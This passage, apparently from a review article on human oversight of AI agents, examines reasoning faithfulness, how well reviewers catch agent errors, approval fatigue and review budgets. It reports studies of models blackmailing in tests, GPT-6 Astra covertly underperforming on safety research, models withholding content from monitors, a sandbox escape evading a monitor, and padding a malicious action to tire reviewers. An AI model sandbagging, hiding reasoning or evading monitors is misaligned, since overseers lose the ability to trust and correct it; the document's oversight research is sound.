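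The conclusion follows, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption. If a model read "the 44 is in pounds" and then ignored the 44 kg completely, β would be zero and the comment would work as well as an edit. Experiments are needed to show how close real models come to this, and the paper's own results suggest that deletion matters only modestly. The researchers scored the verdicts with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. On two sets of claims, the full system scored 0.28 and 0.32. A version that could add guidance but not remove or modify steps scored 0.26 and 0.31.

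The full system's lead over ordinary chat, which scored 0.24 and 0.28, is also uncertain. The lead was 4 points on both sets, but both 95% intervals (−4 to 12 points and −0.1 to 14) include zero. It shrank to 2 points with a larger model of 70 billion parameters. Strong models may use a comment almost as well as an edit.

In these tests, a language model with access to the published fact-check stood in for the expert. Sahnan and colleagues then asked five people, two professional fact-checkers and three researchers, to try both methods on 14 claims. Overall they preferred editing, partly because it left them with one coherent trace instead of several fragments. For one participant, though, the editor misinterpreted the feedback and made the wrong changes, and the reasoning was then hard to correct. A reviewer using this kind of editor therefore needs to check the edit as well as the answer.

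### Whether the written steps drive the answer

Correcting an agent's written reasoning helps only if the model uses that reasoning. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects what produced the answer. They usually test this by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a strict version of the test, in which the experimenter changes one claim, holds every other step fixed and predicts beforehand how the answer should change. If the experimenter changed the written weight from 20 kg to 25 kg, the ordered dose should rise from 300 mg to 375 mg. If it stayed at 300 mg, the written weight would not have determined the dose, even though the text seemed to justify the dose.

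In some experiments, altering a model's reasoning often did not change its answer. For *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted correct reasoning from nine open models at five points. They made changes such as inserting a wrong step, an invented fact or random characters, then let each model continue eight times. In most cases the models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and larger models recovered better. Recovery could more than triple the length of the reasoning.

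The text may still have mattered, because models often recovered explicitly, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". Accuracy fell when the researchers paraphrased the reasoning in a way that suppressed such expressions of doubt. A reviewer who tidies a trace while correcting it could therefore remove useful expressions of doubt.

A model that returns to its earlier reasoning after an inserted error might also return to the incorrect 44 kg after a reviewer's correction. Von Recum and colleagues did not test this. They inserted errors into correct reasoning, using only problems that all the models had already solved, whereas a reviewer inserts a correct step into faulty reasoning.

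Deleting a step is riskier than replacing it, because the model may write the same content again. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found this in *Thought Branches* when they removed a sentence and had models continue many times. They therefore measured both how many attempts it took to eliminate the content and how much the answer changed once it was absent. Important planning statements were hard to eliminate, but removing them changed the answer a lot. If the nurse only deleted "the child weighs 44 kg", the model would still read 44 at step 1 and could easily write the sentence again. Writing 20 kg in its place gives the model a different number to use.

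The most striking sentence in a trace can have little effect on what the model does. Macar and colleagues found that in test scenarios where models resorted to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the decision to blackmail. They also found that hints the models never mentioned could gradually influence the reasoning, and that this influence persisted after the hint was gone.

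A reviewer also cannot rely on asking the model what influenced it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted a hint at the start of a model's reasoning and kept the question the same, so they could attribute a changed answer to the hint. They then asked the model about the change. As the title indicates, the planted reasoning affected the answers, but the models did not disclose it.

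Models are also poor at noticing that someone has changed their reasoning. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that their accuracy was only very modest and that they struggled to identify what had changed. This makes a model less likely to treat a correct edit as tampering, but it also removes a possible safeguard against wrong edits. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may follow a mistaken correction and invent a justification for it. A nurse who converted pounds to kilograms by multiplying by 2.2 instead of dividing would enter 96.8 kg, and the agent could then calculate a dose of 1,452 mg, nearly five times the correct amount.

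### What approval of the text is worth

A reviewer does not need a complete account of the model's computation. In *monitoring monitorability*, OpenAI researchers argue that full faithfulness is unnecessary for most practical purposes, as long as an observer can identify a particular aspect of the model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. In the dose example, the nurse needs to see only the unit of weight.

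Recent models are weakening even this more limited kind of evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are declining. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are declining faster than they expected.

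Models now need to write down less of their working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the AISI research from 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The dose calculation takes a student well under a minute, so a current model could do it without writing anything down. Its visible reasoning might be accurate, but the model would not depend on it for the answer. Written reasoning is better evidence when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without it, and fewer problems are now that hard.

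Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* described tests in which models had to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time on long reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that on shorter reasoning, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions only 1.7% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. A model that can follow such instructions should be easier to correct with a comment, but it can also leave out something the reviewer would want to see. 凤凰网 reports that models still struggle to keep leaving things out over tens of thousands of words, and that AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the results do not show how often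 it happens in ordinary use.

Important decisions can be missing from a model's written reasoning even when nobody asks the model to hide them. OpenAI researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles during safety research. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reports that the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform in most of these sessions. A reviewer who approved each written step would have had little to object to.

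Approval of a thought is therefore weaker than approval of a tool call. If the nurse approves the sentence "the child weighs 20 kg", the model may or may not use that number. If she approves a call that records 20 kg, the tool will record 20 kg whatever produced the request. After correcting the weight, she should also look at the order. A dose of 660 mg would show that the correction had failed, while 300 mg would be right whether or not the model had followed the written steps. (Training on approved reasoning could make the text less reliable still, if models learn to write what reviewers like.)

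Checking actions alone is not enough either. AISI asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while an automatic monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 凤凰网 reports, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

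## How well reviewers find errors in an agent's steps

The nurse can correct the weight at step 2 only if she notices that it is wrong. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats noticing errors as a problem of signal detection, which psychologists study as the ability to tell a signal from noise. For an agent's steps, this means comparing the catch rate with the false-rejection rate, which counts correct steps that the reviewer rejects or makes worse.

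Both rates rise when a reviewer objects more readily. If the nurse stopped every order above 500 mg, she would catch the wrong order for 660 mg, but she would also stop a correct order of 600 mg for a child who weighs 40 kg. A limit of 700 mg would let both through. To stop only the wrong order, she needs better information about the child's weight.

Signal detection theory treats a reviewer's ability to tell correct steps from incorrect ones and their readiness to reject steps as separate quantities. The usual measure of this ability is d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who rejects half of all steps at random catches 50% of the errors but also rejects 50% of the correct steps, so their d′ is 0. A reviewer who catches 84% of errors and rejects 16% of correct steps has a d′ of about 2.

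In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged whether statements that a model had written about how code should behave were correct. They were right about 74% of the correct statements and 49% of the incorrect ones. If everyone who misjudged a correct statement called it incorrect, their d′ was about 0.6, which is poor but better than chance (a d′ of 0). They were about as confident when judging incorrect statements as correct ones.

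As agents improve, a larger share of a reviewer's rejections are mistakes. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 orders, 50 of them wrong, and a nurse catches 60% of the wrong orders and rejects 10% of the right ones. She stops 30 wrong orders, misses 20 and rejects 95 right ones. If a better agent gets only 5 orders wrong, the same nurse stops 3, misses 2 and rejects about 100 right ones, so nearly all her rejections are mistakes. Each mistaken rejection delays a treatment and adds a false label to any training data drawn from her reviews, and she may replace a right dose with a wrong one.

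### Errors that reviewers miss

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could use all of its controls. One task was to work out how much a family would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed.

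The other tasks went better. Five of ten attempts to list tuna appetisers from a recipe site were wrong, as was one of nine attempts to order a pizza. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two of them.

These figures are for the person and the agent together. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured a catch rate by planting errors in a coding agent's work and having 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervise the agent. Each person did six short tasks, and in each task the agent wrote one function. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a silent defect that the automatic checks missed, and in two it had a visible failure that the checks detected. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they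 could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The paper reports that participants readily identified visible failures, but it gives no rate. Participants could not move on until the checks passed, so they had to deal with those failures. The paper also gives no false-rejection rate, so it does not show how often participants damaged correct code.

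The catch rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 participants noticed that a billing function ignored refunds. Only one of 12 noticed that a timetable function merged back-to-back classes, as though a class ending at ten overlapped with one starting at ten. The 39% average therefore depends as much on which defects were chosen as on the reviewers' skill.

Few of the misses came from a complete failure to check. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks:

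| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check of this kind.)

The largest drop was between reviewers who checked something and those who checked something relevant. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge could expose the billing defect. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, the nurse might carefully recalculate 44 × 15 and get 660, as the agent did, without checking the number that was wrong.

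Participants were usually confident even when they had missed something, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. Time spent was a better indicator of success. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, but these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

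After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. Their success with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but they recognised more of the defects that those checks exposed. Practice may account for part of the improvement, since nobody did the second round without feedback. A visible failure may also have made people more careful briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the 1-of-11 figure.

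### Why a reasonable process misleads

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, participants looked at finished runs and judged whether the answer was correct. Those who accepted a wrong answer most often explained that the process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Others gave the same reason for accepting correct answers.

A reasonable process is evidence that a run is correct only to the extent that it is more common in correct runs than in wrong ones. Many wrong runs follow a sensible plan but get one detail wrong. In the dose example, the plan is the same whether the recorded weight is 20 kg or 44 kg, so a reviewer can't tell from the plan whether the weight is right.

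Reviewers also tend to check what is easy to check. In the third study, nine of the 12 participants checked items such as arithmetic, where they could clearly tell right from wrong. Participants often missed errors elsewhere.

Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reported overlooking an agent's original mistake because the agent kept working and they expected it to correct itself later. But Rahman and colleagues found that agents often never detect their first mistake. The most frequent agent error in *When Should Users Check?* was carrying out a different action from the one the agent had described. A reviewer who reads only the description cannot see such an error.

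A missing step is particularly hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a model's explanation of its moral judgment about a scenario with a picture. Some explanations were sound, and others contained a planted flaw. People reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those missing a necessary step, compared with 15.5% of the sound ones. From these rates, d′ (how well people told flawed explanations from sound ones) is about 1.5 for contradictions and 0.7 for omissions.

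A reader can point to a contradiction in the text, but has to supply a missing step from their own knowledge. Park and colleagues suggest that readers may also assume a missing step was left out because it was obvious. In the dose example, the agent skipped the conversion to kilograms. If the screen showed "44 lb" directly beside "44 kg", this omission would become a contradiction that the nurse could see.

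Confident wording lowered the share of explanations in which people reported an error to 41%, from 50% with cautious wording. These rates appear to combine sound and flawed explanations, so confident wording may have made people more reluctant to object without making errors harder to see. Moral scenarios are also an extreme case because they often have no agreed answer to check the reasoning against, which is partly why Park and colleagues chose them.

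### What the display changes

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways to summarise a run. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" display explained the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and showed whether the agent had met each requirement. Participants could always view the full trace. Each participant judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each display.

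| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 s |

(For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict.)

The flowchart did worst on wrong answers, which fits the finding that people accept a reasonable process. But the specification led it by only six verdicts, and each display had its own three tasks, so easier tasks could explain some of the difference. Participants also spent longer with the specification and consulted the full trace more often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display. Some found the specification's list confusing because it separated the answer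 from the steps that produced it. That confusion may have helped by sending them back to the trace.

For the third study, the researchers added the specification to Magentic-UI's ordinary trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace, though the 95% interval for this effect includes zero.

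Accuracy was nearly the same, at 37 correct verdicts out of 48 with the new interface and 35 with the old. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small improvement came entirely from false rejections, which fell from two to none. If the verdicts are treated as independent, the difference in catch rate has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way because there were so few verdicts, so the new interface could still raise or lower the catch rate substantially.

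When participants missed an error, however, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green tick beside each completed requirement raised it. They had prepared the lists of requirements by hand from the agent's own account, so the screen showed a tick even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting a requirement.

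In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) present a system that shows reviewers more of the original evidence. They examined 96 runs by web agents and judged that only 25% of the steps mattered for checking the answer. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches. The system, Hansel, uses a language model to select the web pages that support the answer. It opens them as working pages, with the agent's searches and filters still in place, and highlights the relevant parts. In one run, the agent had looked for a cheap student apartment in Highland Park instead of Detroit. A reviewer could see the wrong location, correct it on the page and keep the agent's other settings.

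Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used Hansel for four answers and a display showing the answer with links to its sources for the other four. Both included the full trace. On tasks they got right, participants took an average of 130 seconds with Hansel and 168 with the comparison display, and they reported less effort with Hansel. They completed half of these tasks without leaving Hansel, but with the comparison display they nearly always used an external browser, sometimes to redo the whole task.

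When the agent's answer was wrong, participants submitted the correct one in 68% of cases with Hansel and 61% without it. When the agent was right, they submitted the correct answer in 96% of cases with Hansel and 89% without it. Each difference amounts to two answers, and the overall difference was not significant. Participants also caught the agent's errors more often than the 68% and 61% suggest, because those who rightly rejected its answer but failed to find the correct one were counted as wrong.

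As in the third Magentic-UI study, the interface made people more confident as well as faster. Average confidence was 6.1 out of 7 with Hansel and 4.8 without it. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct.

Neither study established that its display helped reviewers catch more errors, but together they suggest that reviewers need to see the evidence beside the claim. This saves them a search and can reveal details that a summary leaves out. However, Hansel found only 86% of the pages that the researchers considered necessary, and it sometimes treated the agent's reasoning as text from the page. It also shows only pages the agent visited, so reviewers don't see better sources that the agent never opened.

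A display can also show what the agent did not find. Participants in the second Magentic-UI study asked for this, and one preferred the specification because the other displays gave no sign that anything was missing. In the aquarium task, a reviewer who saw "youth price not found; estimated" would have known to check that price. Hansel can expose a similar gap when it has no supporting page to show. This happened when an agent was asked which accessible bar was closest to a museum and answered from its general knowledge.

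Stated assumptions helped some participants find errors. Several valued seeing the other choices the agent could have made, such as a different day's ticket price. But a system can list only the assumptions that some model or person has identified. If the dose agent assumed kilograms without identifying that as an assumption, a list based on its own reasoning would leave out the one assumption the nurse needs to see.

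More elaborate presentations of reasoning do not reliably help reviewers find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people solutions from GPT-5 in six formats, some with a planted error. With a plain list of steps, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported errors in 7.7% of correct solutions. With a plan followed by its execution, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. Yet slightly more people preferred the plan format (26%) than the list (22%). Each person saw each format only once in this test, so a few answers account for the difference in errors reported in correct solutions.

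Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) seem to report the opposite in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They gave 125 students solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Students who saw an interactive graph identified the exact wrong step 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for those who saw plain text. But unlike the flowchart of the agent's actions, this graph showed the quantities in the calculation and gave each one the same colour in the problem and the solution, so a student could trace a number back to its source. The graph's content may therefore matter more than its shape, though no study has compared the two designs directly.

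When judging whether a solution was right, students scored 85.6% with the graph and 73.5% with text. These figures are less informative because nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%.

Additional explanation has also had mixed results. Kaufman and Murali found that explanations in ordinary language gave programmers no overall benefit. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people used a new display of agent traces to answer questions about what an agent had done, and their accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. The display helped them find information, which reviewers need, but a reviewer can know exactly what an agent did and still miss the error.

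### Small samples and artificial tasks

The studies of web agents and coding agents contained far more errors than a useful agent should make. Half of the answers were wrong in the third Magentic-UI study and in the Hansel study, and two-thirds of the initial solutions were wrong in *Looks Fine to Me*. People who see errors this often have reason to stay suspicious. At work, reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors after long runs of correct steps, especially as their attention declines over many approvals.

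Participants also knew that their job was to check. In the Magentic-UI and Hansel studies, they could search the web for the answer themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Several people in the third Magentic-UI study wanted an easier way to check because they would not put in that much effort in everyday use. But a participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that the tasks had felt unimportant and that they would check more if the stakes were high.

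Errors are harder to define outside a test. One participant in the first Magentic-UI study noticed that the agent had found five of six suitable recipes, and the participant accepted this as good enough. It would be unfair to say the participant missed an error, but recording the task as a success would hide the agent's mistake.

Reviewers in the Magentic-UI and Hansel tests of error finding judged finished work, whereas at a checkpoint the nurse would see the 44 kg figure before the agent used it. She would have much less to read, but she wouldn't have the 660 mg order to make her suspicious. None of these studies measured how often reviewers catch errors at that point.

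## Approval fatigue and the choice of which steps to review

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

Neither figure proves approval fatigue, the fall in a reviewer's attention after many requests for approval. If 97% of the commands were fine, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. People may also reject plans more often than commands without reading them more closely, because a safe plan can still differ from what the user wanted. To separate a reviewer's attention from the quality of the requests, researchers have to plant a request they know is wrong.

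### One planted command

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor hired for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic classifier, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so a second check by these people would have added very little.

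The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when to swap in the dangerous command. If people who clicked quickly got through more prompts, part of the drop would reflect which testers reached the fiftieth prompt rather than fatigue. Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the problem, because about 83% of the testers who saw the command early also failed to stop it.

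The experiment is good evidence that people approve dangerous commands without taking them in, at least in this setting, but weaker evidence about developers at work. The testers were not risking their own code, which may have made them careless, but they also knew they were being watched, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so readers cannot calculate how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones.

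Anthropic also sells the product, and it set up the comparison and used the result to justify changing the product. That matters most for the 89% figure, because the classifier exists to block clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic's earlier account of the system, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. It also mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

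The classifier would probably not catch the error in the dose example. As Anthropic described it, it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, so that text hidden in a web page or file cannot mislead it. It would receive the request to record 44 kg, but not the "44 lb" that a tool had returned at step 1. It also checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside the user's environment, while the wrong weight is an ordinary mistake.

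A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, so for many users the alternative to the classifier was no review. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less informative than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and a language model graded the harm.

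In Claude Code's auto mode, an automatic check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another approach. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. On October 22, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most Claude apps the following week. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

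### Reviewers who gain experience approve more

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed reviewers over months instead of within one session. They studied pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents submitted to public projects between January and July 2025. The data covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten of these requests.

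The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths. In the first tenth, reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' requests, and in the last they approved 42.4%, a rise of 14.5 points. The rise was smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

Better agents could have caused this rise, since developers updated them during those months. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They found that the requests did not get smaller, and that approval of human-written requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. That fall makes a general loosening of standards unlikely, but it would also be expected if agents improved and people did not. They also report that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better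 than the calendar date did, but the two rise together for any one reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate.

The study's main evidence for habituation is that reviewers wrote less. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the reviewers whose approval rate rose most tended to cut their comments most. Some of this link may exist only because someone who approves a change has fewer faults to point out. Reviewers' median response time also rose, from 3.9 hours in their earlier reviews to 13.5 in their later ones, probably because of a growing queue. The study shows that reviewers came to approve more agent code and comment on it less, but it doesn't show how much bad code they approved.

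### Why people click through

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission requests, 47.7% believed they read the requests carefully, about a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Familiarity was the main reason. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Others had too many requests to read or were facing a deadline. One said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose, which was to work faster. Some relaxed for the better reason that the agent was running in a sandbox, where it could do little damage.

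People became less careful with some requests than with others. Three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Their attention therefore already follows risk to some extent, though this is based on their own accounts of how careful they are.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not significant. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval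 without close review than other developers did for six of the seven kinds of action.

Approval prompts sometimes give even a careful person little to examine. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that misused their access to files or could have. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever that script contains.

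Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. If a nurse approves 30 weights because she is in a hurry, the system should not infer that she wants it to approve the next one for her. Her approvals would be equally poor evidence that the 30 weights were correct.

### Choosing steps by risk, reversibility and uncertainty

One way to address approval fatigue is to ask reviewers for fewer decisions and select those decisions more carefully. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope.

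Risk combines the chance of an error with the harm it would do. A step that goes wrong once in 1,000 times but then costs $10,000 has an expected cost of $10, while one that goes wrong once in ten times and costs $20 to repair has an expected cost of $2. The first is more worth reviewing, although the second goes wrong far more often. A reviewer who catches half of the errors saves only half of the expected cost.

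In the dose example, a simple rule based on risk would select step 5, because a drug order can injure a child. It would probably pass over the step that records the child's weight, even though the dose depends on it. A useful estimate of a step's risk therefore has to include the later steps that rely on its result.

When an agent's changes can be undone, one review can replace many small approvals. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. The agent can edit and delete without asking, and the user reviews the net result at the end. By default, YoloFS still requires the user's approval before the agent reads files in the user's home directory, which may contain passwords or keys, because disclosing a secret can't be undone.

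On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer requests to the user. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents detected and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked consistent with the goal, and YoloFS held them so the user could reject them. The user would still have to notice the harmful changes in a longer list than a single prompt would show.

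A reversible step needs review before anyone acts on its result. The nurse can replace 44 kg with 20 kg in the patient's record at any time, but another doctor may already have used the wrong weight to prescribe something else.

Selection by uncertainty sends a person the steps that the agent, or a second model, is least certain about. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to pause before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. This method works only if the agent is uncertain about the steps it gets wrong. The dose agent is not uncertain about the weight of 44 kg because it has overlooked the unit. A fixed rule that compared each new weight with the last recorded one could catch this error even though the agent is certain.

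*When Should Users Check?* presents a model for calculating where to place checkpoints. The model uses the probability that each step is right and the time a person needs to check it. A person who finds an error must return to the last approved step, look through the later steps for the first mistake, explain the correction and wait while the agent redoes the work. More frequent checkpoints add checking time but shorten this recovery. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time.

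In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, this schedule reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the participants preferred it. But the calculation assumes that anyone who looks at a wrong result will recognise it, and that once a step is approved, all earlier steps are correct too. If the nurse approved 44 kg at step 2, the calculation would treat the weight as correct and allow for errors only in later steps.

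### When more review makes a system less safe

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) adds a reviewer who gets tired. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions through and sends the rest to a person. The penalty is 1 for needlessly asking about a safe action, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should have been blocked. If an action is either safe or one to block, the penalty for asking is 1, and the expected penalty for not asking is 50 times the probability that the action should be blocked. The guard should therefore ask whenever that probability exceeds 2%.

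These costs assume that the person always decides correctly. Turan replaces this with a reliability r that depends on ℓ, the number of actions the person has already reviewed:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then catches 90% of dangerous actions at the 30th, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. Each safe action sent for review now tires the reviewer and can make them miss a dangerous one later.

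Turan ran this model on 125 coding-agent actions. With a reviewer capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while the best policy sent 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when every action was sent.

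No human reviewers took part, and the result follows from the assumed fall in reliability. If the catch rate stayed constant, however low, reviewing more actions would always stop more dangerous ones. In the model, the reviewer also starts out perfectly reliable, which Anthropic's testers were far from being, and never gets a rest that would restore attention. The 64–72% figure is not a sensible target for ordinary work, because Turan chose mostly difficult cases and labelled two-thirds of them as needing approval or blocking, while most actions of a useful agent are harmless.

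The guard was also poor at judging these cases. It could catch every dangerous action only by sending nearly every safe one for review too. People may also disagree about what counts as risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and the three agreed only moderately.

An attacker can exploit a tired reviewer by surrounding one malicious action with many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the guard sent 88% of harmless actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard sent only 26%, no attack succeeded until there were about 100 harmless actions.

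### A review budget

Reviewing only selected steps can stop more errors than reviewing every step. Suppose that an agent takes 40 steps and makes a new error in 1% of them, for an expected 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 errors. A person who reviews all 40 steps and catches 13.6% of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did, stops about 0.05 errors and leaves 0.35. Now suppose that 10 of the steps contain 80% of the errors, or 0.32, and that a person who reviews only these steps catches 60% of the errors in them. That person stops about 0.19 errors and leaves 0.21, including the 0.08 in steps that nobody reviewed.

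The 80% and the 60% are assumptions, and the result depends on both:

| Steps reviewed | Errors in those steps | Catch rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 0.40 | 13.6% | 0.35 |
| 10 well-chosen steps | 0.32 | 60% | 0.21 |
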